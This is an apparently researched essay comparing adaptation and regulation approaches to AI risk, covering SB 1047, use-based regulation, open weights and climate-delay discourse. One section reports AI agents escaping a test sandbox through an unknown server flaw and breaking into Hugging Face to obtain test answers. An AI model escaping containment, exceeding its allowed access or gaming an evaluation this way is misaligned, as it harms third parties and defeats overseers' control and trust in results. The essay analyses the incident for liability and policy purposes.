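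Safeguards also fail. Some developers release models without them, and users can get round them with carefully worded prompts. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output, can often remove the safeguards cheaply. Weights sometimes leak, as those of Llama did a week after Meta offered them to researchers. Finally, restrictions block good uses too. Removing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder a bioterrorist, but it would also hinder a student or a scientist fighting a disease.

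These are good reasons to expect that restrictions won't stop everyone, but a restriction can still be worth having if it stops most amateurs. The paper's own recommendations depend on measures taken by developers. Bernardi and colleagues want developers to test models for dangerous abilities and report the results before release, and to release the models in stages so that society has more time to adapt. A staged release is a capability-modifying intervention by their own definition.

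### Adaptation buffers

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a 2025 essay by Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, considers how much time society has to adapt. Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. She replied that the most advanced models cost more and more to train, but the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. She compared this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion because soil contains traces of uranium.

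She proposed using the "adaptation buffer", the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance in the leading models and its wide availability. During that time, governments could stockpile protective equipment against an epidemic, for example, or help power grid operators improve their security. Companies could use the newest models to strengthen software before attackers had anything as good.

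The length of the buffer depends on how fast costs fall. Suppose a capability first costs C and its cost falls by a factor of k each year. An attacker with a budget of B can afford it after ln(C/B) / ln(k) years. If C is $100 million and B is $100,000, the buffer lasts six years when costs fall tenfold every two years, as Mosaic's claim implies. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* estimates that the cost of a given level of intelligence has fallen 40-fold a year, which would shorten the buffer to less than two years. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's figure isn't specifically about training. The buffer can also end immediately if someone steals the weights or a company publishes an equivalent model.

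Toner would lengthen the buffer in two ways. Developers could hold back open versions of the most advanced models for months or years, and they could detect dangerous abilities earlier by testing how much a model helps people make a bioweapon. She therefore accepts some restriction, as long as it is temporary. Suppose hospitals need three years to secure their computers but the buffer lasts two. Delaying the capability by a year would let them finish in time. In such a case, delay and adaptation each make the other more valuable. If nobody prepares, however, the delay only postpones the harm.

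### "Normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more opposed to restrictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign whole factories to benefit from it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

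The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, however, reports that people have taken up AI faster than they took up personal computers, and that at least 700 million use leading systems every week. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that such comparisons count users without measuring how much each one uses AI, and don't account for how expensive early computers were.

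Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, meaning limits on the number of people and organisations that can obtain powerful AI. They argue that it would be very hard to enforce and would make society brittle. If everyone depends on a few companies' models, one flaw exposes everyone, as happened when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They prefer resilience, which includes early-warning systems, better defences, protection for whistleblowers and transparency requirements for some developers. They think these measures would help however AI develops.

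They also favour more competition and open releases of models, but admit that these steps could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course, which is difficult with an open release because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because criminals can use AI without having to redesign a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They argue instead that restrictions gain a few months at most, because openly available models are only months behind the best, and that defenders have coped with similar shocks. Automated tools for finding software flaws surpassed people years ago and were free to everyone, yet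 they became a core part of defence. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk.

If the gap is only a few months, restrictions achieve little, but a hospital also has only a few months to prepare once a capability appears. Narayanan and Kapoor's best available answer is that governments can start preparing before the capability appears. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA is useful against any bioterrorist, whether or not they use AI.

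Narayanan and Kapoor also write that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies". This seems to conflict with the transparency requirements on their 2025 list. Securing a hospital still costs money, which the hospital or the taxpayer must pay. Dennis Clare complained that the fossil fuel industry likewise favoured adaptation because others would pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor do want the money spent, however, and they criticise governments for having invested too little.

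A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, predicted that readers of the 2025 essay would misinterpret the word "normal". The reviewer also pointed out that the essay's argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. Anyone who cites the essay against all AI regulation therefore misrepresents it, much as Trump did with Gates's memo.

### Gradual release

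AI developers make a related argument for releasing models early. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people. OpenAI thought that releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems would give people and institutions time to understand what was happening, and governments time to regulate. It did not want society to have only "one shot to get it right".

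Many small changes are probably easier to absorb than one large one, but only if they come far enough apart. OpenAI expected powerful AI to make progress in the world "much faster", which would leave less time between changes. Releasing one model to a few users before making it more widely available delays its spread, but releasing a series of stronger models as each is ready shows people what is coming without delaying anything.

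In 2019 OpenAI had been more careful with GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. It first released only a smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text. OpenAI later called this "outsized caution", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagreed, saying the staged release already followed the gradual approach and many safety experts had welcomed it given what people knew at the time.

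A more recent text, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, concedes that gradual release may not give society enough time to adapt. It discusses an organisation that would let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that societal resilience can keep pace. OpenAI also says that it is trying to automate AI research and that AI systems may do a significant fraction of its own research by March 2028. It argues that it needs their help to make AI systems safe. But if it succeeds in automating research, new capabilities could also arrive faster, leaving society less time to adapt to each.

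### What is known about resilience measures

Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to make society resilient to AI as "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, while software that detects AI-generated content is at an early stage. For biological attacks, they list quarantines, vaccine stockpiles and screening of DNA orders. These examples come from experience with dangers that did not involve AI, so they are good evidence about AI-assisted attacks only if such attacks resemble ordinary ones in speed and scale.

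AI can strengthen defence. In 2025, for example, a Google system reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit a software flaw. But attackers can use the same kind of tool to find flaws. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite suggests that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. This weakens the argument from software history, because a company can release a security patch far faster than a government can vaccinate a population.

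Adaptation also gets little funding. Everyone benefits from a more resilient society, so each company or government has a reason to let others pay. The British government's AI Security Institute has awarded seed grants worth up to £4 million in total, and Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to several causes, only one of which is AI resilience. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

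Nobody has a good way to tell when a society has adapted enough. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) proposed indicators such as the number of cybersecurity professionals and the size of medical stockpiles, and tried them on Australia. They found gaps, including weak stockpiling for health emergencies, but they had no standard of adequate resilience to compare the country with and couldn't find a detailed enough cybersecurity index. A government could use these indicators to decide what to fund, but not to judge whether a dangerous capability can safely spread.

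In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) worry that resilience will become an "empty buzzword". They note that technology companies already use the word when they oppose regulation, and that it can shift responsibility to people who are told to adjust. They therefore adapted the Australian method to companies that sell AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) and tried it on Microsoft's public documents. By their account, a company makes society more vulnerable by spreading its agents widely, and more resilient by giving customers tools to notice and stop failures.

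### Harms that come too fast or are too large

Adaptation works only if society has enough time to adapt and can recover from the first harms. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI may not meet either condition. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, but AI could create new problems faster than institutions can solve them. Some damage might also be irreversible. If AI put huge numbers of people out of work, the resulting unrest could be harder to deal with than the early job losses.

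Toner admits that buffers may be too short. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". She also excludes AI takeover from her argument, because people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that sudden, drastic economic change is implausible and that the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. A LessWrong forum post, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that AI isn't necessarily like earlier technologies just because its effects are gradual at first. The objection is sound, since slow adoption up to 2024 is weak evidence about systems that can do much more. The post nevertheless suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, because a country facing such a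 powerful technology can't risk slowing its own defences.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restrictions will eventually fail, and that a society that relied on them will then suffer more. That is a strong reason to build defences whatever else governments do. But defences can fail too, so relying only on them carries the same risk. Toner accepts, as do Bernardi and colleagues, that even as costs fall, rules for the most advanced models of the day may remain workable, because few organisations can afford to train them. New dangers would usually appear in those models first, before anyone had time to adapt.

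## The case for regulating uses of AI and not models

Bernardi and colleagues classify penalties for harmful uses of AI as avoidance, a type of adaptation. Some people argue that governments should regulate only uses. Under use-based regulation, someone who commits fraud with a chatbot faces prison, but the company that built the model has no special duties. Under model-based regulation, the company has to test the model, report on it or accept audits, whatever its customers do with it.

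In January 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published Matt Perault's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, a short statement of the use-based case. Perault (2025) argued that rules for building models would protect few consumers and would hurt start-ups. The firm invests in start-ups, so it has a financial interest in the question. In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, it says that its funds run for 10 to 20 years and would suffer if unsafe products turned the public against AI. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who also runs an AI investment fund, made a similar case in 2024 against the Californian bill SB 1047.

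### Hammers, motors and internet protocols

Perault's main premise is that law has traditionally governed what people do with a tool and not how others make it. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and no separate code dictates how to make hammers. American lawmakers likewise put no duties on the early internet's protocols for carrying data, web pages and email, but people who built or used websites had to obey the law.

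*Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024) compares AI models to electric motors, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argued that nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor, so governments should set rules for blenders and, if necessary, ban some kinds of bomb. He credited Narayanan and Kapoor with the point that safety is a property of applications and not of models.

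The history is selective. The writer Gary Marcus, in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, pointed out that people take liability for granted in industries "from cars to airplanes to medicine". Even a16z's guide notes that in some American states, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective design if a safer one was feasible. Ng could answer that a car or a medicine is an application with a known purpose, while a model is a component. That is a good answer for a model that reads X-rays, because its safety depends partly on the scanner and on what the doctor does with the result, but it is weak when the model brings a dangerous ability to every product built on it. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen might do so through a tutoring app as well as a laboratory assistant, and an inspector of tutoring apps is unlikely to look for that.

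Perault also argues that existing law covers most harmful uses, including fraud, discrimination and unfair business practices, and makes no exception for AI. He wanted governments to train prosecutors in the technology and help agencies share information. In its notes to the podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a16z adds that lawmakers should wait to regulate development until they better understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it poses beyond that of existing tools.

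The guide calls regulating development a "bank shot", an indirect shot in pool, and compares two ways to reduce fraud, prosecuting fraudsters and making every toolmaker assess how someone might misuse the tool. Prosecution is probably the better choice for fraud, because fraud happens often enough for courts to gain experience with it, and a fraudster's money can compensate the victims. SB 1047, however, dealt with much rarer and larger harms.

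### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered new versions of such models retrained at a cost of more than $10 million. In June 2024, legislative staff estimated that the main threshold was about ten times the computing power used to train any existing model.

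Developers of these models had to guard against "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included equally severe harm that a model caused with little human supervision, through conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

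| When | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write and follow a safety protocol |
| Before release | Test whether the model could cause a critical harm, add safeguards, and try to make its actions traceable |
| At release | Withhold the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained |
| Each year from 2026 | Hire an independent auditor |
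| After a safety incident | Tell the state's attorney general within 72 hours |

The attorney general could sue developers that broke these rules. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation, in addition to damages.

The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group. Its supporters included Elon Musk and two of the most cited AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Fortune (2024) reported that the AI company Anthropic, after winning several amendments, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh the costs".

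The opponents included a16z, the start-up investor Y Combinator, OpenAI, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a group of trade associations, complained that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". In *Artificial Intelligence*, the chamber says it would instead support requiring some best practices, banning some applications and punishing bad actors.

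The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) received its final votes on 28 and 29 August. The state Senate had approved an earlier version 32 to 1.

### Start-ups, foresight and thresholds

Perault argued that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to legal compliance, while start-ups cannot. This is a good argument against rules that cover every model, but SB 1047 applied only to very expensive ones and, as Brookings pointed out, exempted small start-ups and academics. The bill's opponents had a better argument about its indirect effects. Many start-ups build on models whose weights a large developer has published, and the developer might stop publishing them if it could be sued over changes other people made.

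The legislature's staff gave this worry some support. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the June version of the bill, cites leaked figures, which may be unreliable, that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. It compares this with the additional 200,000 or so tokens, one 65-millionth as many, that can begin to change how a model behaves. Yet the original developer would have remained responsible for altered copies until someone had retrained them with almost a third of the computing power that brought a model under the bill. The staff doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of all those copies.

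Ng objected that an AI company cannot know how people will use its model. In an article for Time, he compared AI developers to makers of computers and pencils, who can't promise that every customer will obey the law. But the final bill required reasonable care against unreasonable risks, not a guarantee, and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A developer can test whether a model helps people make weapons without predicting which customer will try.

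Ng made a stronger argument when he wrote that nobody knew how to stop people from removing an open model's safeguards. If he was right, reasonable care with a very dangerous model might mean never publishing its weights. That would be a loss to researchers and start-ups, so the case for the bill depends on the danger being large enough to justify that loss.

The last premise is that definitions based on computing power go out of date. The committee's staff agreed that a model below the threshold might one day prove dangerous, or that models above it might prove harmless. The final bill therefore required a state agency to update the computing threshold every year from 2027. But only the legislature could change the $100 million cost threshold, apart from adjustments for inflation. If costs fell tenfold every two years, as Mosaic's claim about GPT-3 implied, a developer could match a $100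 million model for $10 million two years later without coming under the bill. The bill could have delayed the spread of a dangerous capability, but not prevented it. A law against fraud doesn't have this problem, because it needs no definition of AI.

### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that he wanted a future bill to focus only on AI in high-risk settings, which would have aligned him with those who favor regulating uses. His veto message doesn't call for a bill that narrow.

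Newsom (2024) made one argument about uses, objecting that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The objection was only partly fair. The bill would have covered a large model that answered routine customer questions, but the developer's duties concerned critical harms, not the quality of those answers.

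Newsom's other main objection was that small, specialised models might become as dangerous as the expensive ones, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". But if small models can be that dangerous, the obvious remedy is to test more models. He also asked whether regulators should look at a system's "actual risks" instead of its size, and they could do that by testing models before release.

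Newsom also wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe, that "safety protocols must be adopted", and that the state might need its own rules if Congress did nothing. His veto therefore supports the claim that SB 1047 used the wrong criteria to decide what to regulate, but it is weak evidence that he wanted to leave model development unregulated.

### When punishment comes too late

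Hacking a power grid and releasing a pathogen are already crimes. Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms his bill addressed and that the question was whether AI would make this easier. His remark supports Perault's claim that the law already covers such attacks, but it also shows why another law against them might add little. The legislative staff quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harm.

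Advocates answer that American law mostly punishes people after they do wrong. In its guide, a16z compares audits and impact assessments to the policing of future crimes in the film *Minority Report*. The threat of punishment also prevents some crimes, but it works best on people who expect to be caught and have something to lose. It may deter a company from discriminating against job applicants but is unlikely to deter a terrorist who is willing to die.

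Society gains from a precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. A company, however, weighs only the loss it expects to suffer itself, which is limited by its assets and reduced by any chance of escaping liability. For example, a $1 million precaution that lowers the chance of $500 million of damage by one percentage point has an expected benefit of $5 million. A company with $50 million in assets and an even chance of escaping liability would expect to save only $250,000 (1% × 50% × $50 million). It would therefore save money by skipping the precaution, though concern for its reputation or its managers' fear of prison might still lead it to take the precaution.

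In the guide, a16z suggests that lawmakers consider capping damages and setting a deadline for claims after a product goes on sale. It argues that huge awards could keep useful products off the market, especially those of small firms. The concern is reasonable, but a cap limits what a rich company can be made to pay, just as small assets limit what a poor one can pay. A cap therefore weakens deterrence most for the largest harms, which are the ones SB 1047 addressed.

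The guide also says that liability rules become "paper tigers" without money and expertise for enforcement, and concedes that officials can verify compliance with development rules more easily than they can prosecute harmful conduct. Zvi Mowshowitz went further on his blog, thezvi, writing that there was no way to enforce limits on use. That is too strong, since police routinely catch fraudsters, but it is closer to the truth when someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer and leaves few traces.

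Regulating models and regulating uses can support each other. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that investigators could trace a model's actions back to it, which would also have helped prosecutors punish harmful uses. A later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a fair statement of the remaining dilemma: early measures based on thin evidence may prove useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared or make prevention impossible.

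### The Hugging Face intrusion

Use-based rules assume that a person decided to misuse a model. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, which measures hacking ability. It had relaxed the models' safeguards and confined the models to an environment whose only link to the internet was a server for fetching software.

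The agents found an unknown flaw in that server and escaped through it. They were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was scoring them on. Over about four days they broke into Hugging Face and took partial sets of answers to a different test, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026).

Law professor Gabriel Weil explained the legal difficulty in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*. If an OpenAI employee had broken in to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable even if it had hired and trained the employee carefully. But the law doesn't treat an AI agent as an employee or a person with duties. The federal computer crime law covers people who "intentionally" enter a system without permission, and OpenAI had asked for a good test score, not a break-in.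 Hugging Face would probably have to prove that OpenAI or its staff had been negligent, but OpenAI holds most of the evidence, and nobody has settled what reasonable care requires in such tests.

The guide's main liability rule also fits the case badly. It presumes that users are responsible for outputs they prompted unless the developer is clearly at fault, as when it intentionally designs a product to do wrong. Here, OpenAI was both user and developer. An advocate of use-based regulation could reasonably reply that OpenAI used the agents and should answer for using them negligently. The guide supports that reply, since it says AI should not excuse anyone from ordinary negligence law. Negligence may also be easier to establish next time. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told AFP that it "shouldn't be so hard" to prove that a company could have foreseen such an incident now that one has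 happened (The Straits Times, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*).

To decide such a case, however, a court would have to say how securely developers should isolate a model and when they may weaken the safeguards. Those are rules for developing models, even if judges make them after an accident rather than legislators before one. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make a related objection to calling the agents "rogue". They want investigators to examine how the company designed the test environment and what its managers decided, as well as what the models did.

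Weil would make developers strictly liable, as the law does with keepers of wild animals, so victims would not have to prove negligence. This would give developers a reason to take precautions that no regulator had thought of. In its guide, a16z criticises proposals that would make AI companies pay even when they had taken reasonable care. Advocates of use-based regulation who accept that criticism need another way to compensate victims when an AI agent causes harm and nobody was careless.

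The Hugging Face case was unusually easy to pursue because OpenAI came forward and could afford to pay. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events but had not identified the models until OpenAI admitted they were its own. Hugging Face's chief executive still said on 31 July that the company would not take legal action at that time. A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September, arguing that it was responsible for its agents' conduct (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group asked the court to prevent further hacking, but OpenAI called the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). By November, the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general were also investigating.

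SB 1047 might not have prevented the intrusion either. The tests and safeguards it required before release did not apply to a model that a developer was using only for training or reasonable evaluation. The developer would still have had the duties that began before training, including having a safety protocol and taking reasonable care. The bill's definition of a safety incident also included a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. If the intrusion met that condition, OpenAI would have had to report it to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it.

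### Weights that nobody can recall

A company can shut down a model that runs on its own computers, as OpenAI could after the intrusion, but it can't recall weights it has published. For this reason, SB 1047 required a shutdown capability only for models under the developer's control. Testing before release is therefore the last chance to keep a dangerous capability out of an open model, and a penalty for later misuse can't replace that testing.

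Advocates reply that open models also make people safer. Ng argued that they let academic researchers study advanced models, find problems and propose solutions. Hugging Face needed an open model to investigate the intrusion into its systems. The leading closed models from Western companies refused to help reconstruct the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish the victim's investigators from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran a Chinese open model on its own computers. The chipmaker Nvidia cited the case when it launched an alliance for open AI security tools, and members of the alliance urged American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely.

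Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that open models without dangerous capabilities benefit the public. But he thought that where attackers have a strong advantage, open access could just as easily help them more than defenders, and he wanted rigorous testing before release to determine which side would benefit more. The incident is good evidence that defenders need capable models they can control, but weaker evidence that everyone should have them, because developers could instead give verified investigators access to versions with fewer safeguards.

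## Does talk of adaptation weaken support for emissions cuts?

Many critics of adaptation arguments say that talk of adapting reassures people about warming and so weakens support for cutting emissions. They worry more about this effect than about whether the speaker is sincere.

In *From denial to resilience* (2020), Christopher Wright, a professor at the University of Sydney, and the climate scientist Michael Mann brought this charge against the Australian government after months of bushfires. They wrote that politicians who had long dismissed climate change now accepted it, but presented local adaptation and "resilience" as the only practical response. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, spoke of building resilience and, before the fires were out, announced a $2 billion plan to expand gas fracking. Wright and Mann called such rhetoric "a softer form of denial". They wanted more adaptation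 themselves, and complained that the government had ignored fire chiefs who asked for water-bombing aircraft two years earlier.

The Australian case is weak evidence that talk of adaptation weakens support for emissions cuts, because the government did little about emissions both when its members dismissed climate change and when they later talked about resilience. The new talk may have protected the government from pressure to change course, or the government might have backed gas anyway. Talk of resilience may have made cuts seem less urgent than silence would have, but easier to argue for than open denial did.

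Economists use the term moral hazard for the risk that the prospect of protection from a harm weakens efforts to prevent it. But a fall in support for emissions cuts isn't always a mistake, because where sea walls can substitute for cuts, people who learn that the walls work have some reason to value the cuts less. The danger is that people overestimate the protection, or support cuts less because they expect walls that nobody builds.

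### Where adaptation fits among arguments for delay

*Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) lists twelve arguments for delay and sorts them into four groups, according to which of four questions the speaker answers "no" to.

| Question | Family | Discourses |
|---|---|---|
| Is it our responsibility to act? | Redirect responsibility | Individualism (consumers should change their habits); whataboutism (others emit more); the "free rider" excuse (others will take advantage of our cuts) |
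| Are transformative changes necessary? | Push non-transformative solutions | Technological optimism (new technology will soon cut emissions); fossil fuel solutionism (the industry is part of the solution); all talk, little action (we already have ambitious targets); no sticks, just carrots (only voluntary measures are acceptable) |
| Are emissions cuts desirable, given the costs? | Emphasize the downsides | Appeal to social justice (cuts burden ordinary people); appeal to well-being (cuts threaten basic living standards); policy perfectionism (only very cautious policies will keep public support) |
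| Are cuts still possible? | Surrender | Change is impossible (society cannot reorganise itself); doomism (it is already too late) |

Lamb and colleagues don't include adaptation among their twelve discourses of climate delay, and they mention it only under the category of surrender. People who think change is impossible may conclude that society has to adapt, and doomism implies that adaptation is the only response left, apart from trusting in God.

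Klaus Michael Meyer-Abich's 1980 forecast that governments would probably not regulate emissions fits well under "surrender" in Lamb and colleagues' typology of arguments for delay. Rex Tillerson's "we will adapt" does not fit there, because he thought the consequences of warming were manageable, and Lamb and colleagues treat doubt about the severity of impacts as separate from delay. Bjørn Lomborg appears under the appeal to well-being, for writing that abandoning fossil fuels quickly would slow the growth that has lifted billions out of poverty. A researcher who used the typology to count arguments for adapting would therefore find the despairing ones under surrender, but would find the confident ones that oil executives and think tanks preferred in other categories or not at all.

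The typology can't show whether any of these arguments causes delay, because Lamb and colleagues did not measure how often people use them or what effect they have. They drew up the list from their own expertise and refined it using testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and media from four countries. They accepted that many of the arguments contain partial truths and that people may offer them in good faith.

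*How 'discourses of delay' are used to slow climate action* (Lamb, 2020), a summary for Carbon Brief, described these discourses as statements with "the purpose, or effect" of limiting action. The two conditions need different evidence. Researchers dispute how far anyone can infer a speaker's purpose. The effect depends on the listeners, so a sincere argument could limit action and a cynical one could fail to.

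Paul Stern, an American social scientist who had worked with three of the typology's co-authors, argued in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay* (2020) that adaptation belonged on the list because emphasising it could delay emissions cuts by suggesting that people had reduced the risk. He also called adaptation critical and often more feasible than emissions cuts, because the risks are usually local and easy to see. Adaptation may reduce some of the risk for a while, but delaying cuts raises it later, and preparing for foreseeable floods does nothing about disruptions that nobody can predict. Stern added that adaptation competes with emissions cuts for resources.

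Stern made similar complaints about his own side. He warned that insisting on transformative change could crowd out smaller measures that governments could take at once, and that dismissing emissions targets as empty could discourage countries from setting them. He offered reasoning but no measurements. Researchers could separately test two parts of his argument about adaptation. One is that people who hear about adaptation feel safer and want fewer cuts. The other is that adaptation takes money that would otherwise have gone to cutting emissions, and this could happen even if nobody's opinion changed.

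### How often think tanks say it

Researchers have counted contrarian arguments for more than two decades but have rarely counted the claim that we will adapt. An early study by Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap covered 224 documents that 14 American conservative think tanks produced between 1990 and 1997. Of these, 71% criticised the evidence for warming, 62% said climate policy would do harm, and 13% said warming would bring benefits. Attacks on policy were therefore common from the start, alongside attacks on the evidence.

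Boussalis and Coan (2016), in *Text-mining the signals of climate change doubt*, updated this work with 16,028 documents that 19 North American organisations published between January 1998 and August 2013. That was too much to read closely, so they used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. They read the ten most typical documents for each group to name it, and ended up with 47 usable topics.

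One of the 47 topics is "Climate adaptation". *Text-Mining the Signals of Climate Change Doubt* lists five keywords for each topic, and the first for adaptation is the surname of Indur Goklany, who wrote Cato's 2008 study. Keywords are ranked by how distinctive they are to a topic as well as how often they appear in it, so this doesn't mean that he wrote most of the documents. It does suggest that these organisations often discussed his work when they discussed adaptation. Boussalis and Coan did not report what share of the collection the topic made up, or record whether each document was for or against its subject. An article praising sea walls and one attacking subsidies for them could therefore fall under the same topic.

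They mainly wanted to know whether think tanks had stopped disputing the science, and concluded that the think tanks had not. Discussion of science had generally grown. Part of the growth came from the Center for the Study of Carbon Dioxide and Global Change, which supplied 4,592 of the documents, mostly reviews of scientific papers. Without its documents, science and policy received more equal attention, though discussion of science still appeared to be rising after 2012.

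A much larger study found a different trend. For *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (2021), Coan, Boussalis and colleagues collected 255,449 documents, totalling more than 174 million words, from 20 conservative think tanks and 33 contrarian blogs between 1998 and 2020. They looked for specific claims instead of topics. At least three volunteers from the Skeptical Science website labelled each paragraph in a sample, without being told who had written it. The researchers then trained a language model on the labels and ran it on about 4.6 million paragraphs. It classified 515,005 of them as containing contrarian claims.

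In the early years, the think tanks attacked climate solutions about as often as they attacked climate science and scientists. After 2008, when Barack Obama was promising climate legislation, attacks on solutions became more common and remained so. In the second quarter of 2009, as the House of Representatives debated a cap-and-trade bill for emissions, more than 40% of the think tanks' claims were that climate policies are harmful. Blogs continued to attack science and scientists most often, although their attacks on policy also grew.

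Among think tanks, the largest change was from attacking scientists to attacking policies. Outright denial of warming or its human cause was never their main subject in these years, so the popular story of a move from denial to delay is only partly right. The two studies also counted different things. A document that summarises a paper on ocean temperatures, for example, counts as discussion of science in the 2016 study, but counts in the 2021 study only if it makes a contrarian claim.

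The largest conservative donors did not mainly favor groups that attacked solutions either. Coan and colleagues had funding records for 14 think tanks from 2003 to 2010. The think tanks that got more of their income from ten central donors, including the ExxonMobil Foundation, made a larger share of their claims against science and scientists and a smaller share against solutions. A sample of 14 organisations is too small to support much more than that.

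Only one of the claims that Coan and colleagues counted in this larger collection mentions adaptation: "Climate policies (mitigation or adaptation) are harmful". That category counts attacks on adaptation, which is nearly the opposite of arguing that we should adapt instead of cutting emissions. The model also identified only 55% of the paragraphs in its test set that made this claim. Coan and colleagues defined 49 more detailed claims, but had too few examples to train the model to recognise them. The model might classify a paragraph like Tillerson's 2012 answer as saying that impacts are not bad or that policies are harmful, or might not count it at all.

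A later study shows that a fixed list of claims can miss an argument. *Enhancing LLMs for Governance with Human Oversight* (2025) applies the same categories to articles from low-credibility websites that people shared on social media in 2022. Two specialists in climate communication checked 914 paragraphs and found contrarian claims in 423. About 65% of those claims attacked solutions, and only 11% denied warming, its human cause or its harm. The specialists also found many false claims about human health that fitted none of the categories, because the original researchers had dropped health from their model as too rare. Arguments for adapting may also be common in these articles without showing up in the counts.

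### What surveys and experiments find

A collection of organisations' texts can't show what readers conclude from them. For *Beyond denial*, Rhodes and Kulin (2026) wrote 48 survey questions based on the twelve discourses of delay and put them to a representative sample of 1,580 Americans in May 2024. They found that beliefs matching most of the discourses were widespread.

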